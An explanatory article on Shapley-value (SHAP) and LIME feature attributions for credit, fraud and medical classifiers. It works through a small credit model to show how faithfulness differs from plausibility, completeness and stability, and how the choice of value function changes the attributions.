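# Shapley-value and local surrogate explanations of high-stakes classifiers: when they are faithful to the model

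## What a feature attribution is and what makes it faithful

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one for each input to a predictive model, meant to show how much each input contributed to a single prediction. Lenders, fraud teams and hospitals attach these lists to individual decisions because few people could follow the models, even with the code. The two best-known methods are SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs on cases similar to the one being explained. Either method can produce a list that looks sensible but misdescribes the model.

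A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes such as "fraud" and "not fraud". It nearly always computes a number first, called the score, and then compares it with a threshold to reach a decision. Whoever sets the threshold chooses which mistakes to accept. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) call this accepting an inductive risk in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. For example, a lender that refuses everyone below some estimated chance of repayment will still lend to a few people who default, and will turn away a few who would have repaid.

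In lending and fraud work, the inputs usually come as a table with one row per person or transaction and one column per feature, such as age, income, missed payments or use of available credit. The usual model for such data is the boosted tree model. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes/no questions about the features that ends in a number, and boosting adds up the outputs of many small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Neural networks pass the features through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions. A language model can also classify text if it is given a final layer that turns its internal representation of the text into scores. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) did this in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*. They used LegalBERT, a model pretrained on 12 GB of legal English, to predict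 which of ten articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a case involved. The features were pieces of words. They tuned a separate threshold for each article because a threshold of 0.5 would have missed almost every case under the rarest ones.

Tree-based models still dominate in finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) surveyed 118 firms and found that gradient boosting made up 32% of reported AI uses and transformers, the family that includes language models, 10%. That survey is two years old, and the share of firms using AI has since risen from 75% to 86% in the October 2026 survey, as reported in Jakubowski (2026), *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*. Firms have good reason to prefer trees. In the credit-risk experiments of *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), two kinds of tree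 ensemble beat every neural network tried. Earlier benchmarks found the same ordering, and the trees' lead over plain logistic regression was real but not overwhelming.

A bank that uses a short linear formula can explain a decision by showing the formula. Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the premise that a simple model is its own best explanation, while a complex one needs a second, simpler model to explain it. SHAP and LIME build this simpler model after the original model is trained, for one case at a time. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), defines attribution narrowly, as splitting a single prediction into contributions from each feature. Examples, rules and counterfactuals ("with this much more income you would have got the loan") are other kinds of explanation.

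A feature's contribution also has to be measured relative to some reference value. For example, we learn little about risk from a patient's blood pressure unless we know how far it is from normal. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) therefore gives every clinical feature a reference value, roughly what a doctor would expect to measure in an average healthy patient.

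The three fields use the lists differently. According to *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), a bank that declines an application on a credit score has to explain which characteristics of the record account for the score. Pointing to a familiar bad sign, such as heavy card use, is not enough. In fraud review, a person usually makes the final decision, under time pressure. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, modelled the test screen in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) on professional tools. It shows the analyst the score, a bar chart of attributions and a few reasons in words derived from the chart. For medicine, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin imagine a doctor looking at a prediction of flu in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME. Sneezing and headache count towards the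 prediction, the absence of fatigue counts against it, and the doctor can compare the list with what she knows before relying on the prediction. That check is misdirected if the list does not describe what moved the score. In the Bank of England survey, 81% of the firms using AI had some explainability method in place and 64% used SHAP.

### A credit model small enough to check

With a model of several hundred trees, nobody has the right answer to hold an attribution against. So it helps to have a model for which everyone does. Take a lender that looks at three yes/no features, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no:

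- A: the applicant has missed a payment
- B: the applicant has high debt
- C: the applicant has a short credit history

The lender's model computes

score = 0.1 + 0.2A + 0.1B + 0.4AB

and the lender refuses anyone who scores 0.5 or more. C does not appear in the formula. The model ignores it.

A and B are independent, and each is true for half of the lender's past applicants. C always equals A, so everyone with a missed payment has a short history, and nobody else does. This gives four equally common kinds of applicant, with an average score of 0.35.

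| A: missed payment | B: high debt | C: short history | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | loan granted |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | loan granted |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | loan granted |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | loan refused |

The applicant who wants an explanation is in the last row, with A = B = C = 1 and a score of 0.8.

Two properties of this model cause most of the problems discussed later. The first is the term 0.4AB, an interaction, which is a part of the score that depends on two features jointly and can't be split into separate effects. Because of it, a missed payment adds 0.2 to the score of someone with low debt and 0.6 to the score of someone with high debt, so no single figure for "the effect of a missed payment" is right for both. Real credit models also have interactions. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* notes that in boosted trees,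 the link between card use and default risk can vary with payment history and the age of the file. The second property is the perfect overlap between A and C. No past applicant has both a missed payment and a long history, but the formula will still give a score for that combination.

### Faithfulness and the properties people take for it

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it accurately describes how the model computes its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe this as reflecting "the true reasoning process of the model", and much of the field has adopted their wording. A faithful explanation of the credit model shows that A and B raise the score, that more than half of the rise depends on the two together, and that C has no effect.

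Two programs can give every applicant the same score but differ in how they compute it. For example, a programmer could replace the formula with a four-row lookup table, or with a decision tree that checks debt first. A method that uses only the model's inputs and outputs cannot tell these programs apart. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many tests of faithfulness rest on a corresponding assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The lookup table shows that this is false if taken literally. The error seems harmless for a loan applicant, who cares about what her score depends on and hardly about the order in which the software reads the columns, but it might matter to an engineer looking for a bug.

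**Plausibility** is how convincing an explanation seems to a person. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) stresses that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was correct. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that her short credit history counted most against her. A loan officer would find this convincing because every refused applicant on file has a short history, but it is false of the model. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but LIME's explanation of one prediction gave heavy weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These words are absurd reasons for classifying a post, but "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples,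 and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The explanation was therefore very probably faithful to the classifier, and it showed that the classifier should not be deployed.

Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending together with reasons that had no part in producing it. They also conclude that asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot test its faithfulness, because people who could assess faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Measuring whether people perform better with explanations doesn't test faithfulness either. If a system highlighted random meaningful words whenever the model was right and random punctuation whenever it was wrong, users would soon learn to trust the predictions with highlighted words and would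 make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

**Completeness** requires the attributions to add up to the score minus some reference score. Lundberg and Lee require it of SHAP under the name "local accuracy". It makes a bar chart of the attributions easier to read, but it is not evidence of faithfulness. If the reference is an applicant with none of the three features, who scores 0.1, the attributions must add up to 0.7. An attribution of 0 to A, 0 to B and 0.7 to C is complete, yet it is wrong about every feature. True statements about the model can also fail to add up to 0.7. The applicant's score would fall by 0.6 without the missed payment and by 0.5 without the high debt. These figures add up to 1.1 because removing either feature also removes their interaction, so both figures include it.

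LIME aims for **local fidelity**, which is closer to faithfulness. Local fidelity is how closely a simple stand-in model reproduces the complex model's outputs for inputs near the case being explained, and Ribeiro and colleagues treat it as the least an explanation must offer to be meaningful. But a stand-in can match the outputs and still use the wrong feature. The stand-in 0.1 + 0.2C + 0.1B + 0.4BC matches the lender's model exactly for every applicant on file, yet it uses credit history in place of missed payments. The difference would show only for invented applicants who have a missed payment and a long history, or no missed payment and a short one, so a fidelity figure depends on which inputs the tester tries. An explanation can also be faithful without reproducing any scores. For example, the statement "the model ignores credit history" is faithful to the lender's model.

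**Stability** means that similar cases get similar explanations, but stable explanations can be unfaithful. If a lender told every applicant that the three features counted equally, its explanations would be perfectly stable, yet they would credit C with a third of the result. Faithful explanations of similar cases sometimes have to differ sharply. High debt adds 0.1 to the score of someone with a clean payment record and 0.5 to the score of someone with a missed payment, so a faithful explanation must credit debt with very different amounts in the two cases.

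Faithfulness to the model is also separate from **truth about the world**. Short credit histories may well predict default, but a faithful attribution still gives C zero because this model does not use it. If the missed payment on the applicant's file is a clerical error, a faithful attribution will still show that it weighed heavily. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns clinical researchers that explanations carry over the flaws of a biased or misspecified model. Sarpong and Commey also warn against reading attributions as causal effects, which is valid only under assumptions about how the data arose that researchers rarely state. For example, a large attribution to blood pressure does not predict how a drug would affect the patient.

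An explanation can be faithful without being informative. A letter that reads "your score was 0.8" is faithful, but the applicant learns nothing from it about how the model produced the score. To be informative, an explanation must also rule out some behaviour of the model that the prediction alone left open. At the other extreme, an explanation could be the model's whole formula, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that often only a complete description of the model is completely faithful. Any useful summary of a large model therefore leaves something out, and a critic can find an input where the omission matters. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. That seems right, but it makes measurement harder. With no formula to compare against, researchers use indirect tests that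 are based on different assumptions and can disagree, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

### What people ask of an attribution

How faithful an attribution needs to be depends on what someone wants to find out. Three questions come up often, and the EU's Court of Justice touched on all of them in a 2025 ruling on automated credit checks. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) quotes the ruling at length.

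*Which features did the model use?* In this example, it used A and B but not C. An auditor asks this question to find features the model should not use. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. A faithful list of features would show that a model relied on the ID, which accuracy figures would not reveal.

*What would change the decision?* This applicant would score 0.2 without the missed payment or 0.3 without the high debt, and either score is below the threshold. A longer credit history would not change the decision. The answer depends on the threshold, whereas an attribution divides up the score. Whether anyone can work out the answer from the attribution needs to be tested.

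Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish several senses in which a lender's decision to refuse an applicant could be wrong. The applicant might have repaid the loan. Or she might not have, but the true risk for people with her features could be lower than the lender's limit, so that the lender broke its own rule by refusing her. That can happen because the model estimates the risk badly or because her file contains an error. The credit formula gives 0.8 for a missed payment with high debt, but only evidence from outside the model could show whether 0.8 is a fair figure or whether she missed a payment at all. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that LIME, even combined with sound intuitions about lending, can reveal at most that the model errs somewhere in the applicant's neighbourhood, which is weak ground for overturning her own refusal. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*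 (2026) similarly argues that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation.

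## The Shapley value of a feature

SHAP is named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out what each player in a cooperative game can expect to gain from playing it. Hart (1990) still describes the result in *Advances in Value Theory* as an advance estimate of a player's payoff, but people who apply it to models usually treat it as a rule for dividing a joint payoff fairly.

A game in this sense has a set of players, and any group of them, from nobody to everybody, is a coalition. A value function, written v, gives the amount each coalition could earn on its own. In an example from Lundberg and Lee, three men together win $1 for every question that the best of them answered correctly. The first man got 5 right, the second 4 and the third none. If the men join one at a time, each gets credit for the rise in winnings when he joins. The first man adds $5 if he joins before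 the second and $1 if he joins after. The second adds $4 if he joins before the first and nothing if he joins after. The third never adds anything. The Shapley values are the averages over all possible orders, which are $3, $2 and $0.

The general formula for player i is

φᵢ = sum over all coalitions S without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where d is the number of players and |S| is the number of members in S. The right-hand bracket is what i adds to S. The left-hand bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three players, this weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one other player and 1/3 for the coalition of both others.

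Shapley did not start from this formula. He started from axioms, which people now usually state as four:

- Efficiency: the payments add up to what the full coalition earns.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same payment.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if two games are added together, each player's payment is the sum of his payments in the two.

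Sobolev's encyclopedia entry *Shapley value* gives Shapley's own set of axioms, which has three because one of them covers both efficiency and dummy players.

Only one rule satisfies all four, and Sarpong and Commey sketch a short proof. Any value function is a sum of simple games, each of which pays a fixed amount if every member of some group is present and nothing otherwise. In a simple game, players outside the group are dummies and get nothing. The members are interchangeable, so they split the amount equally. Additivity then uniquely determines the payments in the original game.

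### From players to features

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, treated the features of a single case as the players. The payoff is the difference between the model's output for that case and its expected output when no feature is known. They wanted to fix a fault in earlier methods, which changed one feature at a time. Suppose a model outputs 1 if either of two inputs is 1, and both are. Masking either input alone leaves the output at 1, so those methods give both inputs zero credit. The Shapley calculation also uses the expected output when both are unknown, which is 3/4, and gives each input half of the remaining 1/4.

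Lundberg and Lee grouped this idea with LIME and several methods for neural networks because all of them explain a prediction as a constant plus one number for each feature present. They defined SHAP values as the Shapley values of the model's expected output given the known features. That expectation is hard to estimate, so they simplified it by treating the features as independent. This gives the marginal value function, which fills in the absent features from background data regardless of the known ones.

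For the credit model, the background data are the lender's past applicants. If nothing is known about the refused applicant, her expected score is the overall average, so v(none) = 0.35. If only the missed payment is known, half of the background applicants have high debt and half have low debt, so v(A) is the average of 0.8 and 0.3, or 0.55. Similarly, v(B) is the average of 0.8 and 0.2, or 0.50. If both are known, v(A,B) = 0.80. Adding C to any coalition doesn't change its value because the formula doesn't use C. A comes before B in three of the six possible orders and after B in the other three.

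| Order | Rise when A joins | Rise when B joins | Rise when C joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A before B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B before A | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |

The values sum to 0.45, which is the difference between her score of 0.80 and the average of 0.35. The missed payment accounts for a little more than half of this difference, high debt for the rest, and the short credit history for none of it. The value for C is correctly zero, although C looks just like A in the lender's records.

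### Computing the values

Three features form 8 coalitions, and d features form 2^d, so 20 features form 1,048,576. If the lender fills in absent features with values from 100 stored applicants, a single explanation takes more than 100 million runs of the model. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit of exact calculation at about 20 features.

The simplest way round this is to sample some of the orders. In the credit model, a single random order credits A with either 0.20 or 0.30, so it is always off by 0.05. The average over 100 random orders has a standard error of 0.005, and halving that takes four times as many orders. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which applies Shapley values to ranking and discarding pieces of context, gives a guarantee for the general case. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) proves that with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimates from m random orders are all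 within

B √( 2 ln(2d/δ) / m )

of the exact values, where B is the most that one player can add or take away. Take 20 features and a score between 0 and 1, so that B is at most 1. To be 95% sure that no attribution is off by more than 0.05, the formula asks for about 5,300 orders, and for an error of 0.01 it asks for about 134,000. Each order involves some 20 evaluations of v.

These are worst-case figures. For the credit model with 100 orders, the formula guarantees only an error below 0.09, which is many times the standard error. If the computed value function can be wrong by up to ε, a second term in the theorem adds 2ε to the bound on each attribution's error, and drawing more orders does not reduce that term.

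**KernelSHAP**, the general-purpose estimator that Lundberg and Lee introduced, replaces the averaging with a regression. Each coalition becomes a row of zeros and ones marking which features are present, and v of that coalition is the number to predict. KernelSHAP fits a constant plus one coefficient per feature by least squares, and gives each coalition of s features the weight

(d − 1) / [ (number of coalitions of size s) × s × (d − s) ]

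The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the fit must match those two exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that when the regression covers every coalition, its coefficients are the Shapley values. In the credit model, C gets zero and can be left out. The constant must be 0.35, and the coefficients a and b must sum to 0.45. The two remaining coalitions, A alone and B alone, have equal weight, so the fit minimises (0.20 − a)² + (0.15 − b)², which gives a = 0.25 and b = 0.20, as before.

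With more features, the weights become very uneven. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine features has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. LIME solves a similar regression with weights chosen by rule of thumb, and its coefficients are generally not Shapley values.

The regression is attractive because each evaluation of v helps to estimate all the coefficients at once. Lundberg and Lee (2016) tested the regression in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* on two decision trees, one using all of its 10 features and one using 3 of 100. They repeated every estimate 200 times at each sample size. For the same number of model runs, a regression with a penalty on its coefficients came much closer to the exact values than averaging over random orders did.

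*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) gives, up to a constant, the number of coalition evaluations that suffice for ordinary sampling variance to dominate the estimation error. Under its assumptions, this number is on the order of d log⁴ d for KernelSHAP and d log² d for LeverageSHAP, a variant that chooses coalitions differently. Without the constants, a bank can't calculate how many model runs it needs. But both expressions grow only somewhat faster than the number of features, d, whereas the number of possible coalitions, 2^d, doubles with each added feature.

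How coalitions are sampled also matters. According to *Adalina* (2026), an unbiased version of KernelSHAP draws coalitions of size s with probability proportional to 1/(s(d − s)), where d is the number of features, so very small and very large sizes are the most likely. LeverageSHAP samples every size with equal probability. Within *Adalina*'s framework, the best distribution is between these two, with probabilities proportional to the square root of KernelSHAP's. The paper also cites an artificial value function on which a version of KernelSHAP does worse than its leverage-based counterpart by a factor of √d, which is tenfold with 100 features.

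*Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) presents a new algorithm that draws coalitions without replacement, so it never runs the model on the same coalition twice. But it performed only about as well as the existing method in the R package shapr, which draws with replacement.

In practice, people often fix the number of coalitions they evaluate. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, computed Shapley values for language models that classify a text in one pass, treating each word as a feature and deleting it to make it absent. The limit was 512 coalitions, which gives exact values for texts of up to nine words. The clinical note in the paper's triage example has 19 words and therefore 524,288 coalitions, so 512 is about one in a thousand. A reader who sees only the bar chart cannot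 tell an exact calculation from an estimate. Repeating the estimate with a new sample of coalitions would at least show whether the order of the bars holds.

### Why trees are easier

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced TreeSHAP, an algorithm that computes exact Shapley values for tree models, including boosted trees, without sampling or listing the coalitions. By additivity, an ensemble's Shapley values are the sums of those for its trees, so the algorithm can handle each tree separately.

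A single tree can also be written as a sum, with one term for each leaf, the end point where the tree stores a number. Suppose the lender's model is a tree that splits on missed payments and then on debt, with four leaves holding 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8. At a split on an absent feature, TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights them by the proportion of training cases that went each way, as *Fast TreeSHAP* (2021) explains. Here each branch gets a weight of one half. The leaf holding 0.8 therefore contributes 0.20 to the expected score when neither feature is known, 0.40 when one is known, and 0.80 when both are.

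| Leaf | v(none) | v(A) | v(B) | v(A,B) | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (no missed payment, low debt) | 0.025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.0125 | −0.0125 |
| 0.2 (no missed payment, high debt) | 0.050 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.0750 | 0.0250 |
| 0.3 (missed payment, low debt) | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.0375 | −0.1125 |
| 0.8 (missed payment, high debt) | 0.200 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.3000 | 0.3000 |
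| Sum | 0.350 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.2500 | 0.2000 |

The only players in a leaf's game are the features that the tree tests on the path to that leaf, and all other features are dummies. The Shapley weight of a coalition depends only on its size. TreeSHAP can therefore traverse the tree once, tracking the proportion of coalitions of each size that flow into each branch.

The number of steps grows as T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D the maximum depth. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) compares this with T × L × d × 2^d for the direct calculation, where d is the number of features. For 30 features and 500 trees, each with depth 6 and 64 leaves, the first expression is about 1.2 million and the second is about 10^15. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) later reduced D² to D.

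"Exact" here means exact for the value function that TreeSHAP uses. The training proportions define their own value function, and Sarpong and Commey note that TreeSHAP also has a marginal version, which gives different attributions when features are correlated.

### Networks that output the values directly

Neural networks lack this structure, and running one hundreds of times per case may be too slow for a fraud team that has to explain a steady stream of transactions. In amortized estimation, the team first trains a second network, the explainer, which takes a case and outputs all its attributions in one pass. FastSHAP (Jethani et al., 2022) trains the explainer to minimise KernelSHAP's weighted squared error, averaged over many cases and randomly drawn coalitions. The exact Shapley values minimise that error for each case, so the team doesn't need to compute them as training targets.

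Errors are harder to detect with an explainer network than with KernelSHAP, where an analyst who doubts an estimate can draw more coalitions. The network gives the same answer every time, and it can have a low average error during training but still make large errors on unusual cases, which are often the ones under review. A team could check it by running KernelSHAP with many coalitions on a sample of such cases. Delaunay used plain KernelSHAP to keep the baselines simple and reproducible.

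### Limits on exact computation

Computing exact Shapley values for a model that one can only run and not inspect requires evaluating all 2^d coalitions, unless one has other information about the model. Every coalition has a non-zero weight in the Shapley formula. If a method skips one, the model's output there could be anything, and the attributions would change with it.

Access to the model's internals helps with trees, but there is no fast exact method for all models unless P = NP. This follows from efficiency, which requires the Shapley values to sum to the score minus v(none). Anyone who can compute them can therefore also compute v(none), the model's average output. A neural network can be built to output 1 when its yes/no inputs satisfy a given logical formula and 0 otherwise. If all combinations of inputs are equally likely, its average output is above zero exactly when some combination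 satisfies the formula. Deciding whether one exists is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard.

For independent features, Van den Broeck and colleagues proved in 2021 that computing exact SHAP values is as hard as computing the model's average output, and no harder. That average is easy to compute for trees, but hard even for logistic regression if the attributions divide up the predicted probability. If they divide up the log-odds instead, which are a weighted sum of the features, each feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, as Lundberg and Lee point out.

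Such hardness results concern the worst case. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, stress that an NP-hard problem can still be solvable in practice. For example, a lender whose model uses 12 features can test all 4,096 coalitions.

### How much the axioms settle

Lundberg and Lee see uniqueness as a strong reason for every method of this additive form to use SHAP values. Their theorem assumes three properties. Local accuracy is the same as efficiency. Missingness requires that any feature absent from the case receive zero attribution. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before, the feature's attribution does not fall.

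The theorem draws on a result that Peyton Young published in 1985. As Hart explains, Young replaced additivity and the dummy axiom with the requirement that what a player receives depend only on what he adds to coalitions. Young kept symmetry, as did the 2016 paper by Lundberg and Lee. The 2017 paper drops it as redundant, but it is not redundant given the properties as printed there. For example, a rule that always adds features in the order A, B, C assigns them 0.20, 0.25 and 0 for the applicant. This rule satisfies all three properties but is not the Shapley value. Restoring symmetry repairs the theorem without changing SHAP's values. The uniqueness claim depends on symmetry because no other property rules out an arbitrary order.

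Even the repaired theorem only determines how to divide a given value function, not which one to use. If the values of absent features were drawn from past applicants who resemble this one in the known features, the same axioms would assign part of the blame to her short credit history, even though the model doesn't use it.

The lender can also choose which output to divide among the features. Suppose it explains the decision, coded as 1 for refused and 0 for granted, rather than the score. Only applicants with both A and B are refused, so v(none) = 0.25, v(A) = v(B) = 0.50 and v(A,B) = 1. Missed payment and high debt now get 0.375 each, so the missed payment is no longer the main reason.

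Delaunay compared Shapley values computed from probabilities with those computed from log-odds. The choice matters when a classifier is nearly certain. Removing one of two redundant cues might lower the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 while the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943. In the experiments, log-odds had no consistent advantage on natural text. They were better at recovering planted rules in which either of two cues was enough, and worse when the rule needed both. Both versions satisfy the Shapley axioms, so the axioms don't determine which to use.

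It is also unclear why an explanation should divide the score fairly among the features. Features aren't owed a share, and a person who asks about a refusal usually wants to know something else. Without her high debt, the applicant's score would have been 0.30 and she would have got the loan. But a reader could easily take the Shapley value of 0.20 for high debt to mean that the score would have been 0.60, still a refusal. The 0.20 is an average over situations where the lender knows about her missed payment and situations where it doesn't, and only one of these is her actual situation.

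Lundberg and Lee tested their values against human judgement. They told the story of the three men to 52 people recruited online and asked them to divide the money. They also asked 30 people to divide a sickness score that was 5 for a patient with either fever or cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. Both groups' answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the rival methods. This is decent evidence that people who are asked to share out credit do it roughly as Shapley did, but not that the shares help with any other task, such as predicting the effect of removing a symptom. For a patient with both symptoms, the Shapley values are +1 for fever and +1 for cough, so the cough appears to raise the score, but curing it would raise the score from 2 to 5.

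## What it means for a feature to be absent

The Shapley formula uses a score for every coalition of features, and all but one leave out at least one feature. The lender's program can't run without a value for the payment record, so whoever computes the attribution has to decide what to use when that feature is left out. This decision determines the value function, and there are four main choices. In the formulas, f is the model, x is the case to explain, S is the set of known features, X is a random past applicant and E is an average over such applicants.

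- Baseline: v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest). One reference applicant, b, supplies all the missing values.
- Marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]. Past applicants supply the missing values in turn, whether or not they resemble x in the known features.
- Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]. Only past applicants who match x in the known features count, and v is their average score.
- Causal: v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]. The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality and means that someone sets the known features from outside. The other features then respond as a causal diagram of the world predicts.

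The causal version needs a diagram, which the lender doesn't have. The other three give these numbers for the refused applicant, if the baseline is someone with none of the three features:

| | Baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| v(none) | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| v(A) | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| v(B) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| v(C) | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| v(A,B) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
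| v(A,C) | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| v(B,C) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| v(A,B,C) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Shapley value of A (missed payment) | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.117 |
| Shapley value of B (high debt) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.217 |
| Shapley value of C (short history) | 0 | 0 | 0.117 |

The marginal and conditional columns differ only for coalitions that contain C but not A. Everyone on file with a short history has also missed a payment, so under the conditional value function, knowing C is enough to infer A. Whichever of the two features is added first gets all the credit for the missed payment. Each is added first in half of the orders, so they share the credit equally, even though the program never reads C.

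The value for high debt also rises slightly, from 0.20 to 0.217. High debt adds more when it joins after the missed payment is known, and including C tends to make the missed payment known earlier. If the lender deleted the unused credit-history column, the conditional values would return to 0.25 and 0.20 without any change to the model.

The baseline and marginal versions are closely related. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe the marginal kind as an average of baseline attributions, with the baseline drawn at random from the data. The lender's file has four equally common kinds of applicant to draw from:

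| Baseline applicant | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment, low debt | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |
| No missed payment, high debt | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Missed payment, low debt | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Missed payment, high debt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |

Each row compares the refused applicant with one other person, and any feature with the same value for both gets an attribution of zero. The marginal figure of 0.25 for the missed payment therefore averages comparisons in which it counts for 0.40 or 0.60 with comparisons in which it counts for zero. Using a single baseline avoids this averaging, but someone then has to justify the choice of baseline.

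The marginal version takes all the missing values from the same past applicant, so it keeps the links among the missing features and breaks only their links with the known ones. Some programs draw each missing feature separately, which also breaks the links among the missing features. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model that multiplies two 0/1 features that are always equal and take the value 1 in half of the rows. Its average output is 0.5 if the two values come from the same row and 0.25 if they come from different rows.

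### Breaking the dependence or respecting it

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function but approximated it with the marginal one. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent. Features in lending data rarely are. Researchers disagree about whether the definition or the approximation was the mistake.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that the marginal value function is the right definition of a feature's absence, rather than an approximation to the conditional one. The paper starts from the premise that an attribution should describe what the program does with its inputs, and that these inputs cause the output. To measure what a cause does, one has to set it and leave everything else alone, rather than merely observe it. If we learn that someone missed a payment, we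 also expect a short credit history, but typing a 1 into the program's field for missed payments does not change the field for credit history. Setting some fields and averaging over the others as they normally occur gives exactly the marginal value function, without assuming that the features are independent. It also requires no theory of how payments and credit histories affect each other in the world, because the only causal claim is that inputs determine output.

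Their second premise is that a feature the model ignores should get zero credit. In their example, a model outputs the first of two yes/no features that always agree. The conditional value function gives half of the credit to the second feature, even though the model ignores it.

This does not violate Shapley's dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to the value function, not the model. Once the value function uses C as information about A, C is no longer a dummy player. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model they fitted to data on 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional method gave non-zero attributions to the other seven.

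Another objection to the conditional method is that it fails when data are sparse. Suppose no other patient has exactly the same blood pressure, weight or age as this one. Any single feature then identifies the patient, so the first feature added gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every feature the same attribution whatever the model does. Even tiny measurement noise can cause this. Counting near matches as matches helps, but the attributions then depend on how close a match must be.

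Sundararajan and Najmi prefer the baseline version, which they prove is the only method that satisfies a set of axioms about the model itself. One of their objections to averaging over the data is that it can give unequal credit to features that a model treats identically. If a model adds two features and both are high, the one whose high value is rarer gets more credit. Janzing and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, since the rarer value moves the output further from its average. The uniqueness proof assumes a baseline has already been chosen, so it can't be used to choose one.

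*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) treats an absent feature as unknown. The value of a coalition should then be the best estimate of the score given the known features, and the conditional average is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error. Janzing and colleagues cite this paper as an example of an attempted improvement to SHAP that makes it worse.

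Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, add a different premise, that models which behave identically on all realistic cases deserve the same explanation. They trained a neural network on US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when the entry for sex was flipped. The resulting network made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data and was equally accurate. Averaged over the data, its marginal attribution to sex was zero, but the two networks had similar conditional attributions.

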